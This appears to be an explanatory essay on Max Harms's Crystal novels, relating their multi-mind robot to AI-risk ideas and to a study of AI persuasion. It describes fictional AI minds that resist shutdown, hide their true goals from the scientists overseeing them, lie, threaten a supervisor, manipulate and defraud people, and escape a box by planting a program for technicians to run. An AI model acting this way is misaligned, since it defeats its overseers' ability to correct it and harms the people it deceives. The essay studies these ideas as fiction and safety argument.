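# Max Harms's Crystal Society Novels and Their Confined Artificial Mind

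## What are the Crystal novels, and who wrote them?

The Crystal trilogy is a science fiction series by Max Harms, a researcher who works on keeping artificial intelligence under human control. The books are *Crystal Society*, *Crystal Mentality* and *Crystal Eternity*. Their main narrator, Face, is one of several artificial minds that share a single robot in a university laboratory. The scientists who study the robot believe it has only one mind. Face and the others hide what they are and work to get free.

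Readers who would rather meet the story fresh should stop here, because the summary below and the later discussion give away the whole plot.

### The world and the plot

The story takes place in 2039. The blurb for *Crystal Society* on the review site Goodreads describes a world much like the present one, but more connected and unequal. Automation has put hundreds of millions of people out of work. The rich can repair their bodies and approach immortality while famine spreads among the poor. Private companies have carried people to the Moon and beyond, but the bases there serve mainly as government trophies and hiding places for extremists.

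In the novels, humanity has also met aliens, whom people call the Nameless, but has gained nothing from the contact. First contact came in 2023. The aliens' ship took fourteen years to reach Earth, which puts its arrival at about 2037, and it has stayed in orbit ever since. The Nameless have no mouths and no normal language, and they share no technology. They do send abusive messages. In one, quoted on Goodreads, they call Earth "poisoned with perverts and evil things" and complain about fish.

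The scientists call their robot Socrates. It runs on a crystal computer that looks far too advanced for humans to have made. By the third book, Face knows that the crystal is one of many Nameless machines.

*Crystal Society* begins with Face waking up. In the first chapter of Harms's *Sociedad, Trilogía Cristal Libro Uno* (2021), the free Spanish edition, she learns that some scientists have discussed destroying the minds in the robot. Her siblings, as the minds call one another, have woken her because none of them understands people well enough to win them over. The minds hide how many of them there are, find a way to reach the world outside the laboratory, and later come up against the Nameless.

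At the start of *Crystal Mentality*, Face has hijacked an alien ship and set course for Mars. The colonists there left Earth to escape its technology, and the android is coming uninvited. Meanwhile, the siblings' alliance breaks down, and they fight for control of the crystal and a base they built from the wreck of an alien vessel.

Harms's *Eternidad, Trilogía Cristal Libro Tres* (2021), the Spanish edition of *Crystal Eternity*, begins five days after that battle. Zephyr, a human captain loyal to Face, has brought the crystal to an Indian station on Mars, where Face wakes to find herself the only mind running in it. Two siblings, Growth and Vision, have already copied themselves elsewhere, and she sets out to reach Earth before they destroy everything she values.

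In the prologue to the first book, an unnamed speaker, looking back, tells the reader that the reader's world is a prison. The speaker says that the God who runs the prison is the speaker's sister, and that humans made them both. The speaker presents the trilogy as the story of its own rise to godhood.

### When and how the books came out

Harms told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with an interview podcast, that he began writing *Crystal Society* in 2014. The trilogy therefore predates the language models behind today's chatbots. In a 2025 essay on the influence of fiction, Harms recalled that when he first wrote about AI, talking with a computer in ordinary language was still clearly science fiction.

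The first book came out before 22 January 2017, the publication date listed on Goodreads, because the same page has reader reviews from 28 January and the end of February 2016. The copyright line also gives 2016. The Goodreads date may be that of a revised Kindle edition, since the page describes the Kindle edition and the text was revised at least once. The Spanish translation includes the version number 1.3.0.

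Sources conflict on when the paperback first appeared. Open Library's *Crystal Society* (2020) record lists one dated 27 March 2016 from CreateSpace, then Amazon's self-publishing service, but Harms wrote in a 2025 comment that he had not made paperback copies until recently. The record was imported automatically from Amazon, so it does not prove that anyone could buy the paperback in 2016. Dated reviews show that the book itself was out by late January of that year.

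Goodreads lists 17 January 2017 as the publication date of the second book, *Crystal Mentality*, and the earliest reviews there are from that February. The copyright line of *Crystal Eternity* gives only the year 2017. All three long novels therefore appeared within about two years, and the first two are more than 550 pages each.

Harms published the novels himself, with what he later called "pretty minimal effort". He gave the first one away and promises in its front matter that it will always be free to everyone. Its Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 licence lets anyone copy or adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit him. Harms also specified that the novel will enter the public domain on 1 January 2039, the year in which its story takes place.

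Other people reused the free text. A Goodreads reviewer mentioned in 2019 that the Methods of Rationality Podcast had recorded the first two thirds as an audiobook. Artifacs, a publisher of free Spanish e-books, translated *Crystal Society* in 2020. *Crystal Eternity* had stricter terms. Harms reserved all rights to the English original but gave Artifacs permission for a Spanish version, which it edited from a Google machine translation.

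### Harms before he joined MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit best known for arguing that AI much smarter than people would be very hard to control and could wipe out humanity. According to MIRI's *Max Harms* page, Harms has been a researcher there since 2017, working mainly on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its human operators correct it, change it or shut it down.

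Harms was not yet a MIRI researcher when he wrote the first novel, *Crystal Society*. He began it about three years before he took the job, and readers were reviewing it at least eleven months before. He very probably wrote *Crystal Mentality*, which came out in mid-January 2017, before joining too. Only the third book could overlap much with his time on the staff. Harms also did not write the trilogy to illustrate his own proposals on corrigibility, which he wrote up in 2024.

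He was already familiar with MIRI's ideas, though. The author's note in the Spanish editions describes him as an AI researcher, software engineer and writer whose life revolves around the rationality community, which formed around LessWrong, a website about clear thinking and the future of AI. The note lists helping MIRI among his past projects but does not mention a job there. His other projects include running a course in critical thinking and giving talks on cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. The biography on AbeBooks' *Max Harms* page dates his commitment to preventing an AI catastrophe to 2009. Harms says he grew up on Frank Herbert's *Dune* and came to the field after stumbling on the technical work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. So *Crystal Society* is best read as the work of a committed member of that community who knew its arguments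 well in 2014 but had not yet made a career of them.

Harms has no degrees. He told 80,000 Hours that he went to private school for three years and then briefly to public school, where he fought with his teachers. After that his parents kept him at home and mostly let him teach himself subjects including calculus. He later spent a few years at college, but money was short, and when he moved across the country he could not transfer his credits. He suspects that this history contributes to his sense that the world may be "crazy", but he also doubts it, because he thinks it more likely that an unconventional family led to the homeschooling than the reverse.

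### Rationalist fiction

Harms calls himself a writer of rationalist fiction, a genre in which characters pursue their goals intelligently and the plot follows from what they do and how their world works. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling that drew many readers into the LessWrong community.

Harms explained his version of the rule while discussing *Red Heart*, his 2025 novel. Under this rule, an author may choose any starting situation, however unlikely, but must then write only what would realistically happen next, without steering events toward a better story. Anything that will make the book exciting must therefore be in the premise. In the Crystal novels, the big liberties are the Nameless and their computer, and the front matter includes a promise that there will be no miracles.

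By Harms's own rule, the book fails if a scientist in the laboratory misses something obvious only because the robot needs to escape, and readers can fairly complain. Harms seems to welcome such complaints. He said he had probably fallen short in *Red Heart*, and that people should read it and yell at him.

He is strict because readers pick up beliefs from stories without noticing. In the 2025 essay he admits that he once confidently told someone at a party that Disney does not own Disney World, which he had read in a science fiction novel. He argues that fiction should leave people better at predicting the real world, and that the danger of absorbing false beliefs is greatest on subjects they know too little about to catch the mistakes.

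A novel is still not a forecast. Every detail an author adds makes a story feel more believable but less likely to come true, since the chance that two things both happen can never be higher than the chance of either alone. Harms accepts this and says that any particular story of AI disaster is almost certainly wrong. He suggests changing a detail to see whether the danger goes away. For example, a reader could ask whether a scene in *Crystal Society* would turn out the same if the robot ran on an ordinary computer.

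### The ideas behind the story

The novels rely on several concepts from the study of AI risk. The most basic is the goal-directed agent, which is anything that chooses its actions for their expected results. Such an agent need not have feelings. Harms describes intelligence as a kind of steering, and says that AI researchers use "goals", "values", "preferences" and "drives" to mean much the same thing. Each sibling in the robot has a single built-in goal, called its Purpose. Face's Purpose is to understand humans and have their esteem.

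Alignment is the match between what an AI steers toward and what people want, and also the work of achieving that match. Intelligence does not guarantee alignment, because a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any goal, a claim researchers call the orthogonality thesis. Harms thinks that even a slight mismatch could be very bad in a machine much smarter than people. He adds that philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what is good, so people would not know which goal to choose even if they could install one exactly.

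An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Harms's example is money, which is equally useful to people who want to grow coffee, become famous or end factory farming. Staying alive is also an instrumental goal, as Face works out within moments of waking. Death does not trouble her in itself, but she has to go on existing because she could not know anyone or be adored by anyone if she were dead.

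Harms makes the same point against an argument he attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that machines will not try to preserve themselves because they did not evolve. Harms answers that although evolution gave humans a wish to live for its own sake, an AI needs only a goal that it cannot achieve once switched off. Face, for example, protects herself despite having no survival instinct.

AI boxing means keeping an AI safe by limiting its contact with the outside world. Harms lists the claim that an AI is stuck in a computer among the common objections to worrying about AI. But people have to read what a boxed AI writes to get any use from it, and a clever enough AI may talk or trick them into helping it. At the start of *Crystal Eternity*, Face has no limbs, cameras or speakers, only one cable that carries text, and she thinks of herself as being in a box. She gets control of the station's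 computers when the technicians at the other end run a program she wrote for them to find.

Harms got the idea for the series from the last of these concepts, the singleton, which is a single agent that holds decisive power over the world. He recalls that when he started writing in 2014, people commonly assumed there would be only one powerful AI, because the first to arrive would use its head start to take over. He still considers that a plausible danger, but for the novel he asked what would happen if several AIs with different goals arrived at once, inside the same robot. He now pitches the result as *Inside Out*, Pixar's 2015 film about the emotions in a girl's head, with an android in place of the girl and competing AIs in place of the emotions.

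## Why does one robot hold several minds?

The scientists in *Crystal Society* set out to build one mind and believe they have succeeded. They assemble the AI from separate goals and expect these to merge once they share a body, but the goals remain separate, so the robot holds several minds.

### The crystal and the software

Harms keeps the hardware and the software distinct. The hardware is a solid crystal, half a metre long, in the robot's chest. Its surface is milky, and some kind of fluid moves slowly inside it. Points on the crystal carry such high voltages that it works as an apparently endless battery. The researchers want to copy the power source but cannot find a way to open it. Almost by accident, they have discovered that the crystal also computes, far faster than any human supercomputer, and that it exchanges data as light.

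People wrote the software. La Sapienza, the university in Rome that found the crystal, let an international team led by the scientists Sadiq Naresh and Yan Chun build an AI on it, and later a robot to carry it, which the siblings call Body. Face defines a mind as a computer with a purpose and the ability to learn, and people gave her both.

The crystal mainly provides spare capacity. In one status report, Body gives the share of memory in use as effectively zero per cent. The siblings can therefore add a whole new mind without crowding the others, and they do so during a short pause in a conversation. On an ordinary computer, the new mind would presumably have taken processing time from the rest, and a technician might have noticed. This part of the story does depend on the impossible machine, but the split into several minds comes from the software, so it could happen without alien hardware.

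### How the plan for one mind failed

The scientists call the AI's separate goals "goal threads". Naresh explains the plan to Socrates in the first chapter. He says that no single part of a human brain contains the conscious self. Each hemisphere can think, and the two would presumably form separate identities if a surgeon cut them apart. The corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres between them, connects them so closely that a person feels like one being. Naresh expected that his threads would likewise have to merge into one self, because they would be richly connected and have only one body to steer.

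The threads communicate by placing experiences in a common memory, which is closer to lending out part of a mind than to sending a message. But each thread also has private thoughts, and each runs its own copy of Yan's vision software and learns to see whatever serves its Purpose. Harms compares this to a farmer and a hunter looking at the same plant, where the farmer sees a weed to pull up by the root and the hunter sees that an animal has recently torn off a piece of leaf.

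Face later wonders whether Naresh would have been satisfied if all the threads had shared one system of perception. She thinks the real problem is that every thread sees itself as an individual and wants to keep existing. She also doubts that it could be otherwise. Part of having a goal is resisting its removal, and she asks herself whether a person would accept a moderate sum for an operation to remove all sexual desire.

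The robot's habit of saying "we" is a warning, but Naresh takes it for a quirk of grammar because his tests have shown a unified sense of self. Then the robot asks him whether he is going to kill one of the siblings. His team removed Vista the day before and installed a slightly different version that morning. Naresh considers this maintenance on a subprogram and thinks only Socrates as a whole could die. The siblings reply that "I" and "we" are different, and he starts muttering about a deeply pathological failure to integrate.

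Naresh is partly right about integration, though. In the emergency that follows, the siblings think together so quickly that Face cannot tell from the memory afterwards who contributed what. She wonders whether Naresh was closer to success than he knew. But the siblings separate again once the danger passes. In a later interview, most of them get bored and go off to read the web, leaving Face and Vista to pay attention, and Face feels stupid without the others.

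### Who the siblings are

Each sibling's name describes its Purpose, and most siblings have several names. Wiki is also the Librarian, for example, and Growth is also the King. The table leaves out the Advocate, a mostly silent mind that protects the siblings from one another. Strength, which the table mentions, is the currency that siblings earn from one another and spend to control Body.

| Sibling | Purpose | A scene in which the Purpose decides |
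|---|---|---|
| Growth | To become stronger in every way, including skills, reputation and resources | When Face promises money to a web design firm, he spends strength to punish her and forbids any debt or contract without his consent. |
| Safety | To keep the minds alive | When Myrodyn, a new ethics supervisor, orders the robot to turn off its cameras, he keeps them on in case the scientists mean to disable it. |
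| Vista | To perceive everything, from every point of view | She has agreed to listen to Naresh for the group, but becomes absorbed in how well his trousers fit. Nobody hears 14 minutes of what he says. |
| Wiki | To know all there is to know | He wants to tell a friendly programmer that the siblings deleted his football program as useless and forgot his face because he does not matter. |
| Dream | To be clever | Myrodyn has forbidden questions. Dream burns much of his strength on a witty reply that contains one, which exposes the robot's disobedience. |
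| Heart | To care for people | A Goodreads reader suspects Heart of giving away the robot's presence on a space shuttle without Face's knowledge. |
| Face | To know humans and have their esteem | When American soldiers arrive to guard the laboratory, she has Body admit to feeling relieved, although Safety fears that this sounds like a wish to survive. |

In the early chapters there are six siblings besides the Advocate, and Heart joins them later. The robot correctly tells the scientists that it has six goal threads, but it gives them a false list. The list includes Growth, Vista, Wiki and Dream under harmless descriptions, an obedience thread that the siblings have secretly killed, and an invented thread for unity. It omits Safety and Face.

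### Why the others made Face

Naresh's discovery brings in Mira Gallo, then the ethics supervisor, who wants to disconnect the whole system. The siblings believe the last disconnection killed everyone in the robot. Some want to escape, but an earlier attempt failed quickly and left them paralysed for 19 days. Dream suggests persuading the scientists that the robot is healthy. Growth argues that they are in this position because they don't understand people, and proposes creating a new sibling to understand people for them.

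The majority agrees. Body tells the scientists that it may be able to repair the integration problem itself, and Naresh is curious and talks Gallo into letting it try. The supposed repair adds another mind to the several that Body already has.

Face doesn't help in the crisis that led to her creation. She wakes with logic and access to all her siblings' memories, but she cannot yet see, and at first she cannot tell a human mouth from an eye. One sibling protests that she is an investment and not yet useful. Dream rescues them with a speech about dogs while Face mostly watches.

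The siblings still treat her as a full member from her first moments, giving her enough of their strength to control Body. She has just briefly considered attacking them for letting relations with the scientists get so bad, and she is surprised that they would trust a newborn with power she could use against them.

A Goodreads reviewer objected to this in June 2021. The reviewer thought the other minds would have been better off with a temporary mind that regularly had to persuade them to keep it, and that it should have cared about intelligent life in general instead of only humans.

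Harms gives part of an answer two chapters later. Any sibling can divide itself into temporary parts, which Face calls aspects, and set each to a different task. But the more it divides, the less intelligent each aspect becomes, which is dangerous in an emergency. Creating a complete new mind avoids this loss. Face says that she and Safety exist so that, under pressure, someone can attend to a goal they all share while the others stay focused on their own tasks. The siblings also needed someone who would apply herself to people, because none of the existing ones cared enough to do it.

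That explains why the siblings wanted a whole mind, but not why they gave it this goal. They needed help with humans, but they created a mind that wants human esteem for itself. Face sees the difference at once and describes helping the others as outside her own Purpose. The scientists had made the same mistake when they gave the first threads useful-sounding goals and assumed that the threads would serve the project. In the siblings' defense, they had only moments to decide.

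Face causes problems within hours. She spends strength to stop Wiki from speaking frankly, and she wants time with Body that the others would use differently. A few days later she is offering foreign programmers money that the group does not have. The reviewer's point about intelligent life is also right. Face is the siblings' expert on outsiders, but she cares only about humans and ignores Naresh when he talks about the Nameless, the aliens whose ship is in orbit.

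Later in the trilogy she considers using Wiki's trust in her against her stronger siblings, though Wiki still thinks of the group as allies. The minds that made her did so to keep themselves alive, but they also created another rival. She was not the only cause of the later war over the crystal, since other siblings had ambitions too.

### Harms's question about many AIs

Harms put several AIs in one robot to ask what would happen without a singleton. He told 80,000 Hours that the question has since become more practical, because the leading laboratories are closely matched and the world may end up with many different AIs. He says the siblings are all somewhat misaligned, each trying to do the most creative thing, the most persuasive thing, or whatever else fits its goal. The setting let him write about an AI that has to escape human control and deal with rival AIs at the same time.

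The siblings share one robot, with one mouth and one pair of hands, and Gallo can shut them all down together. This gives them strong reasons to cooperate that AIs belonging to competing companies would not have. So if the siblings get along in the laboratory, that is only weak evidence about whether separate AIs would.

Harms also gives an economic reason for having several minds. At a gathering of the scientists, Body cites David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist, who showed that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Face wonders whether this explains her own family. Vista is better at seeing and Wiki at theorising, so each may do better by trading with the other than it would alone with twice the capacity.

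The argument is sound if the only choices are trading and not trading, which are the two Ricardo compared. But a strong enough sibling could also get rid of its partner and take over the partner's share of the crystal. Body offers humans the same argument as a reason to trust it, and the argument has the same gap there.

### Minsky's society and Pixar's

A Goodreads review from January 2016 compared the novel with *Inside Out* and a "society of mind". *The Society of Mind* is a 1986 book by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder activates simpler agents that find a block, grasp it, move it and let go, and these simpler agents have no concept of a tower.

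Socrates fits Minsky's account well in some ways. Neither the robot nor Minsky's mind has a central self in charge. Minsky also thought that when an agent's subordinates quarrel for too long, the agent loses control to a competitor. Something similar happens on Face's first day. While Dream and Wiki argue about whether to ask Naresh where the crystal came from, nobody notices that he is already speaking to them, and Face uses the last of her strength to answer him.

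The comparison fails on the point that mattered most to Minsky. He wanted to show how intelligence could come from parts that have none, but every sibling can already reason, plan, bargain and lie. His agents are more like the mindless parts that together give the siblings their skill with language. Body, which Face doesn't regard as anyone, turns the siblings' concepts into speech in any of twelve languages. Face also builds statistical models to work out which words sound best, and programs to catch wrong tenses.

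Harms pitches the book by comparing it to *Inside Out*, in which five emotions share a control desk inside a girl named Riley and fight over it much as the siblings fight over Body. The film cannot have given him the original idea, because it came out after he had started writing.

But the emotions in Pixar's *Inside Out* all love Riley and disagree only about what is good for her, so the story can end with them learning to work together for her sake. The siblings have no one whose happiness would settle their arguments, because Socrates is a character they perform for the scientists and they value Body only for what they can do with it.

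### Do smaller minds explain anything?

The most serious objection comes from a Goodreads review by a reader called Ajam, who gave up about 17 per cent of the way through. Ajam wrote that Harms tries to explain a thinking machine by filling it with smaller thinking machines, and so ends up "ignoring the entire original problem". Philosophers call this the homunculus problem, after the little man who supposedly sits in a person's head and watches what the eyes see, an account that doesn't explain how the little man sees.

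Harms raises this problem in the first chapter. To convince Gallo and Naresh that the robot has repaired itself, Dream compares the robot's mind to a mansion full of dogs. The dogs are its thoughts. Dream says its goals used to be rival handlers calling the pack in different directions, but now a single head handler keeps the goals in balance. Face immediately sees that the speech only moves the conflict inside the head handler, and that Dream hasn't explained why the goals in there wouldn't be separate beings too. Naresh nods along, and Face guesses that he imagines the handler feels unified because he does.

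Ajam is right that the novel does not explain where intelligence comes from. Face can reason from her first second, and Harms never shows how. The only ability he explains step by step is sight, which Face has to build up from patches of light and lines, using a mind that can already learn.

The smaller minds do explain, though, why Socrates behaves so inconsistently. He can be tactless in one sentence and charming in the next. He asks a blunt question about murder and then claims to have been merely curious. Each sibling is fairly consistent, and the inconsistency comes from their all having to speak through one robot. In the same way, a historian can explain a parliament's contradictory laws by describing its parties, without explaining how a politician's brain works. Readers seem to have used the book this way. The June 2021 reviewer had doubted that it was useful to think of a person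 as a collection of parts, but after reading the book found it at least a good metaphor. Someone with a strong Face, for example, would care a lot about what other people think.

### Are the siblings too human?

Other readers had the opposite worry, that the minds seem too human. In a 2019 Goodreads review, a reader named Max said the siblings were enjoyable but perhaps too relatable to be realistic. Christopher Galias nearly stopped reading a quarter of the way in because some of the themes seemed too anthropomorphic, though he allowed that the story might explain this.

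The novel partly explains why its minds seem so human. The scientists designed the AI to copy human thought, and the narrator, Face, is obsessed with humans and wants them to like her. She imagines her siblings as people. She pictures Vista as a naked woman, then dresses her in high-tech glasses and a suit covered in sensors. She pictures Wiki as a bald old man in a toga with a large book on his lap. Vista finds this irrelevant and slightly annoying. When Face adds a kiss to a scene that she and Dream are imagining together, Dream stops it because he finds pornography predictable, and tells her that he is incapable of embarrassment.

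The siblings talk like a family, but they can be very cold. They did nothing when the scientists came for the previous Vista, who begged and fought, because they knew a replacement would arrive. Wiki would kill a child to learn something trivial if he were strong enough and faced no consequences. Vista had secretly worked out how to erase Body's knowledge of language so she could sell translations to the others. When Face discovers this by accident, Vista admits everything, because the trick would not have worked for long and a reputation for honesty is now worth more to her.

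Admirers praised this mixture. Hadas Sloin, a neuroscientist, wrote in 2024 that the siblings were foreign enough to be believable as AIs and familiar enough to identify with. Max Savenkov made much the same point in 2023, and called most of the siblings psychopathic in the sense that they neither understand people nor want to. Eric Herboso wrote in 2019 that most authors make their AIs either too human or impossible to understand, and that Harms had found a middle ground. These readers were judging the siblings partly against other fiction, and their praise doesn't prove that a real AI would be like Wiki.

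The complaint applies most strongly to Dream. After Wiki wins their argument about the crystal, Dream agrees to ask Naresh the question, then puts Wiki to sleep for an hour so that Wiki, the sibling who most wants the answer, will not hear it. Dream admits that he dislikes finding out he was wrong. Face calls this dislike irrational, since noticing a mistake is the first step to correcting it. The punishment reads like a brother's grudge, though it could be defended as a way to discourage future challenges.

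## What does Face want, and where does that goal lead her?

Face's Purpose is to know humans and to have them know and admire her. She first feels pleasure when she learns that the scientists are studying the robot, because they are trying to know her. In *Sociedad* (Harms, 2021), she says she wants every human to esteem her, to fear and adore her at once, to treat her as sacred, and to think about her as much as she thinks about them. However famous she becomes, she will want to be more famous.

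The items on this list require people to be alive and paying attention, but not to be happy, healthy or free. The goal also has no natural end, because there will always be someone who does not adore Face enough.

### How she studies people

Face is about five hours old when she first tries out what she has learned. She has studied human bodies on the web, largely through pornography, because she can pause and replay recordings. At the scientists' weekly gathering, she has Body offer Marco, a young programmer, a choice between a kiss and oral sex, and ask whether kisses are more common only because they are more convenient. Marco shrieks and his colleagues laugh, but the siblings do not recognise the sound as laughter, and Face wonders whether she has endangered everyone in the robot.

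Within a few days, Face learns to read smiles, frowns and fear. She keeps a file on everyone she meets and writes programs to simulate their behaviour. When Captain Zephyr first walks in, Face ranks her attractiveness by percentile and finds a web page that Zephyr abandoned in her teens. Face learns from it that Zephyr comes from Wisconsin and has no surname. After Body interrupts Angelo Vigleone, one of the university's directors, Face guesses that he likes to be in control and makes a note to apologise to him in private. To give Body a warmer voice, she listens to four or five audiobooks at once.

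Face thinks of goodwill as something she can build up and use, much as the siblings earn and spend strength. She treats humour as another tool. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, she says that she finds nothing funny but has worked out why people do. She reasons that laughter evolved as a signal to a group that it was not in danger, and that a joke is a surprise that turns out to be harmless. She suspects that sexual selection then refined the habit, since someone who can keep surprising you is probably clever.

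### What a human life is worth to her

At the same gathering, Gallo warns her colleagues that the robot would kill a child just to learn something, if its values happened to favor it. She is right about at least Wiki, who is pleased that she has worked this out. Face thinks first of her own reputation. She decides that the scientists are holding the robot to an unfair standard, since humans also kill one another.

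Gallo leaves while Body is answering her. Body thanks Vigleone by name, because Face wants everyone to see him as an ally, and says that any of the scientists would do terrible things if circumstances demanded it. It claims to care sincerely about helping humanity, a lie that even Wiki supports, although he usually insists on facts. Then it suggests that Gallo is being emotional and asks how it can help her. The scientists seem pleased. Yan tells the robot not to worry, because humans are good at looking after one another.

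Heart does not exist yet, but she and Face would have had different reasons for what they said here. Face sees a true warning as a problem if it lowers her standing, and counts an offer of help as a success even if nobody accepts it. A mind that cared about people, as Heart does, would have to ask whether Gallo was right and whether the others would be safer if they believed her. It might still lie, for instance if it expected the scientists to shut down a robot that could do a lot of good. But unlike Face, it would need a reason related to people's welfare.

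It is hard to tell from the outside whether the robot wants to help people or to please them, because either motive could produce the same answer. In another passage on Goodreads, the robot tells Myrodyn what it would do if its work as a baker put human bakers out of business. It would share its improvements with them, help them plan, and write to governments on their behalf. If no aid came, it would try to earn enough to support them itself. Myrodyn smiles at this, then covers his mouth.

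Face can threaten someone without disliking him. When Myrodyn learns that the robot no longer wants to obey, Face has Body lean over his desk and tell him in a deep voice that it can kill him if he refuses to cooperate. Moments later he guesses that the robot still holds several minds, and she feels a rush of pleasure because he understands them. Before the meeting ends, she tells him she hopes he will be a good friend, and he raises an eyebrow and goes back to his notes.

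### Being liked as a stand-in

People tend to like those who treat them well, so being liked is a rough measure of having done some good. A mind that pursues being liked for its own sake will use any means, including ones that do people no good. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone makes it a target.

Naresh's calculus lessons are a small example. Face searches the web while he teaches the robot. When he notices and tells the robot to concentrate, Wiki wants to explain that the siblings can do several things at once and that the lesson is beyond them. Otherwise, Wiki says, Naresh will think he can solve the problem by making them pay attention. Face stops him, arguing that Naresh enjoys being the teacher and does not need to know their limits. So Body apologises and promises to do better. Naresh likes having a promising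 pupil, but he is a scientist trying to find out what his machine can do, and on reflection he would surely want the truth.

Face is less careful with people who do not know who she is. Posing as a Ugandan telecommunications company, the siblings ask programmers around the world to build them e-mail tools. Face writes warm praise to a design firm in Shanghai, and spends much of an afternoon thinking of ways to stall another programmer who will soon expect his money. The siblings agree to eventually send junk mail, so that the programmers take them for spammers, cut them off and stop seeking payment. Face can accept this plan despite her desire for esteem because the programmers will despise the company, and she can use another name.

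She also runs many false dating profiles and hires actors to keep the relationships going. The people in these relationships may be happy, and she is doing well as measured by their fondness. But they are fond of someone who does not exist, and most people would not choose such a relationship if they knew what it was.

The profiles also give Face only part of what she wants. Her Purpose is to be known as well as admired, and people who fall for a false profile or admire Socrates don't know her. Her pleasure at Myrodyn's guess suggests that she values being known as she is, which could have made her more honest. But in the laboratory she might be killed if she revealed the truth, so she usually settles for admiration under a false name.

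Real AI systems can now do part of what Face does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI or a person, and then rate it again. The AI moved them 6.0 points further than elite debaters did, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. After eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and messages of about 50 words.

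So Harms was right that a machine could become very persuasive, but the method in these experiments is not much like Face's. She wins people over by modelling them one at a time, while the AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Human persuaders who relied on stories, personal values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The researchers told the AI what to argue, so they tested its skill, not whether an AI would come to want what Face wants.

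Hackenburg and colleagues report that false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. If a company trained a system to produce that feeling as a stand-in goal, the training would not favour true claims over false ones.

### Survival as a means

Face needs to stay alive in order to be adored, and almost any other goal would also give an AI reasons to survive, to stop anyone from changing what it wants, and to gather skill, money and computing power. AIs with very different goals should therefore tend to seek the same things. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described this pattern in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

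Gallo gives her colleagues a version of the argument, saying that an AI that wants to protect itself might steal, run away, disconnect its own hearing to avoid orders, or put humanity into frozen sleep to be a little safer. Face thinks this makes no sense, because she wants to be popular and has no wish to kill anyone. But Gallo is talking about what an AI might do to stay alive, whatever else it wants, and Face has needed to stay alive since her first minute.

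The siblings are an imperfect test of the argument, because Growth and Safety have the goals it predicts as their Purposes. Growth's appetite for resources is therefore not evidence for the argument, but Safety's origin supports it. An earlier generation of siblings each needed to survive in order to pursue other goals, so they created the first Safety, whose whole Purpose was survival.

Face, Wiki, Vista and Dream are better evidence, since none of them has survival or power as a Purpose, yet all four want to live and all four compete for strength. Face wants e-mail partly because it would let her question people without spending strength on time with Body. Even for Growth, survival is a derived goal, because he has to survive to get stronger. He spends strength to have Body ask Naresh about killing a sibling.

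The scientists miss the difference between a built-in goal and a derived one. Naresh says that Monday's tests proved his team had removed the robot's wish to survive. Dream uses those tests to assure Gallo that no goal thread is devoted to self-preservation. This is false because Safety exists. Even without Safety, it would mislead her, because the other siblings value survival as a means to their goals and the tests check only for a mind that values it as an end.

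The argument's main weakness is that having a goal does not make an agent plan ahead. Sacrifice, the sibling whose Purpose was obedience, is a counterexample. She could keep obeying humans only if she stayed alive, but according to Wiki, she used up her strength as fast as she gained it, fighting every action that humans had not ordered. The siblings had no private thoughts then, so she knew immediately when the others first moved to kill her, yet she neither made peace nor tried to save herself.

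A goal can also be too modest to require much. If Face had wanted only for Naresh to enjoy his afternoon, escape would not have been worth the effort. The argument is strongest for agents that plan far ahead and always want more, as Harms wrote Face to do.

In *Crystal Mentality*, Face's efforts to gain power and survive begin to displace her pursuit of esteem. In another passage on Goodreads, she compares herself with her stronger siblings and reflects that humans are valuable but nothing compared with the power and precision of custom machinery. She still wants people's esteem, but she cannot have it if her siblings destroy her, and knowing how to charm people is little help against minds that have spent thousands of hours on engineering. The book's blurb on Goodreads describes her as "fleeing the humans whose love she craves".

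### Face as narrator

Face narrates most of this, so readers hear what she is thinking while Body says something else. They know that the offer to help Gallo is a tactic, but also that Face is hours old and afraid of being killed. A January 2016 reviewer on Goodreads called the siblings "essentially sociopathic" and, in the same sentence, "surprisingly sympathetic". Another reader, Grace, described in 2019 the underlying tension that the scientists might find out the truth and destroy the siblings out of fear. From Gallo's point of view, the danger is that the truth will stay hidden.

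Harms leaves Face's point of view early on. The seventh chapter follows Gallo, in the third person, as she sits in her office, and within a few pages readers know her better than Face does. Gallo has lost her excitement about the crystal and grown distant from her children, and she feels like herself only in company, which tires her. Face has searched the web for Gallo and found almost nothing, and has helped to present her to a roomful of colleagues as overcome by emotion.

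The prologue deserves the most suspicion. Its speaker goes on to tell Face's story in the first person, so she is presumably Face, speaking long afterwards and perhaps much changed. She tells her audience that death in their world is not the end, and twice begs them to believe her. She describes the loss of forty-six human friends as agony. Yet in the first chapter she says that her kind does not know happiness, sadness or anger as humans do. She does report waves of pleasure and pain, so the grief may be real in some form, but she describes it in terms that will move a human.

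Face admits to adjusting the story for her listeners. She says she calls their God a woman only because she guesses that they will be more comfortable that way. She made the same kind of guess about Naresh and Vigleone. Her listeners are human too, so they have something she wants, and one reason she gives people for seeking the truth is that they will then be able to know her.

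## How do the scientists try to make the AI safe?

The scientists build a drive to obey into the robot and later add a guard to protect that drive. By the time Face wakes, this attempt has failed, but the scientists don't know it. Throughout, they can inspect and replace any part of the robot's mind. After Face arrives, they try again with a better guard and with Heart, a sibling who cares about people.

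### The drive to obey

Naresh's team, which handles the robot's goals, gave it an obedience drive from the start, some weeks before Face existed. This drive, called Sacrifice or the Slave, was one of the first five siblings.

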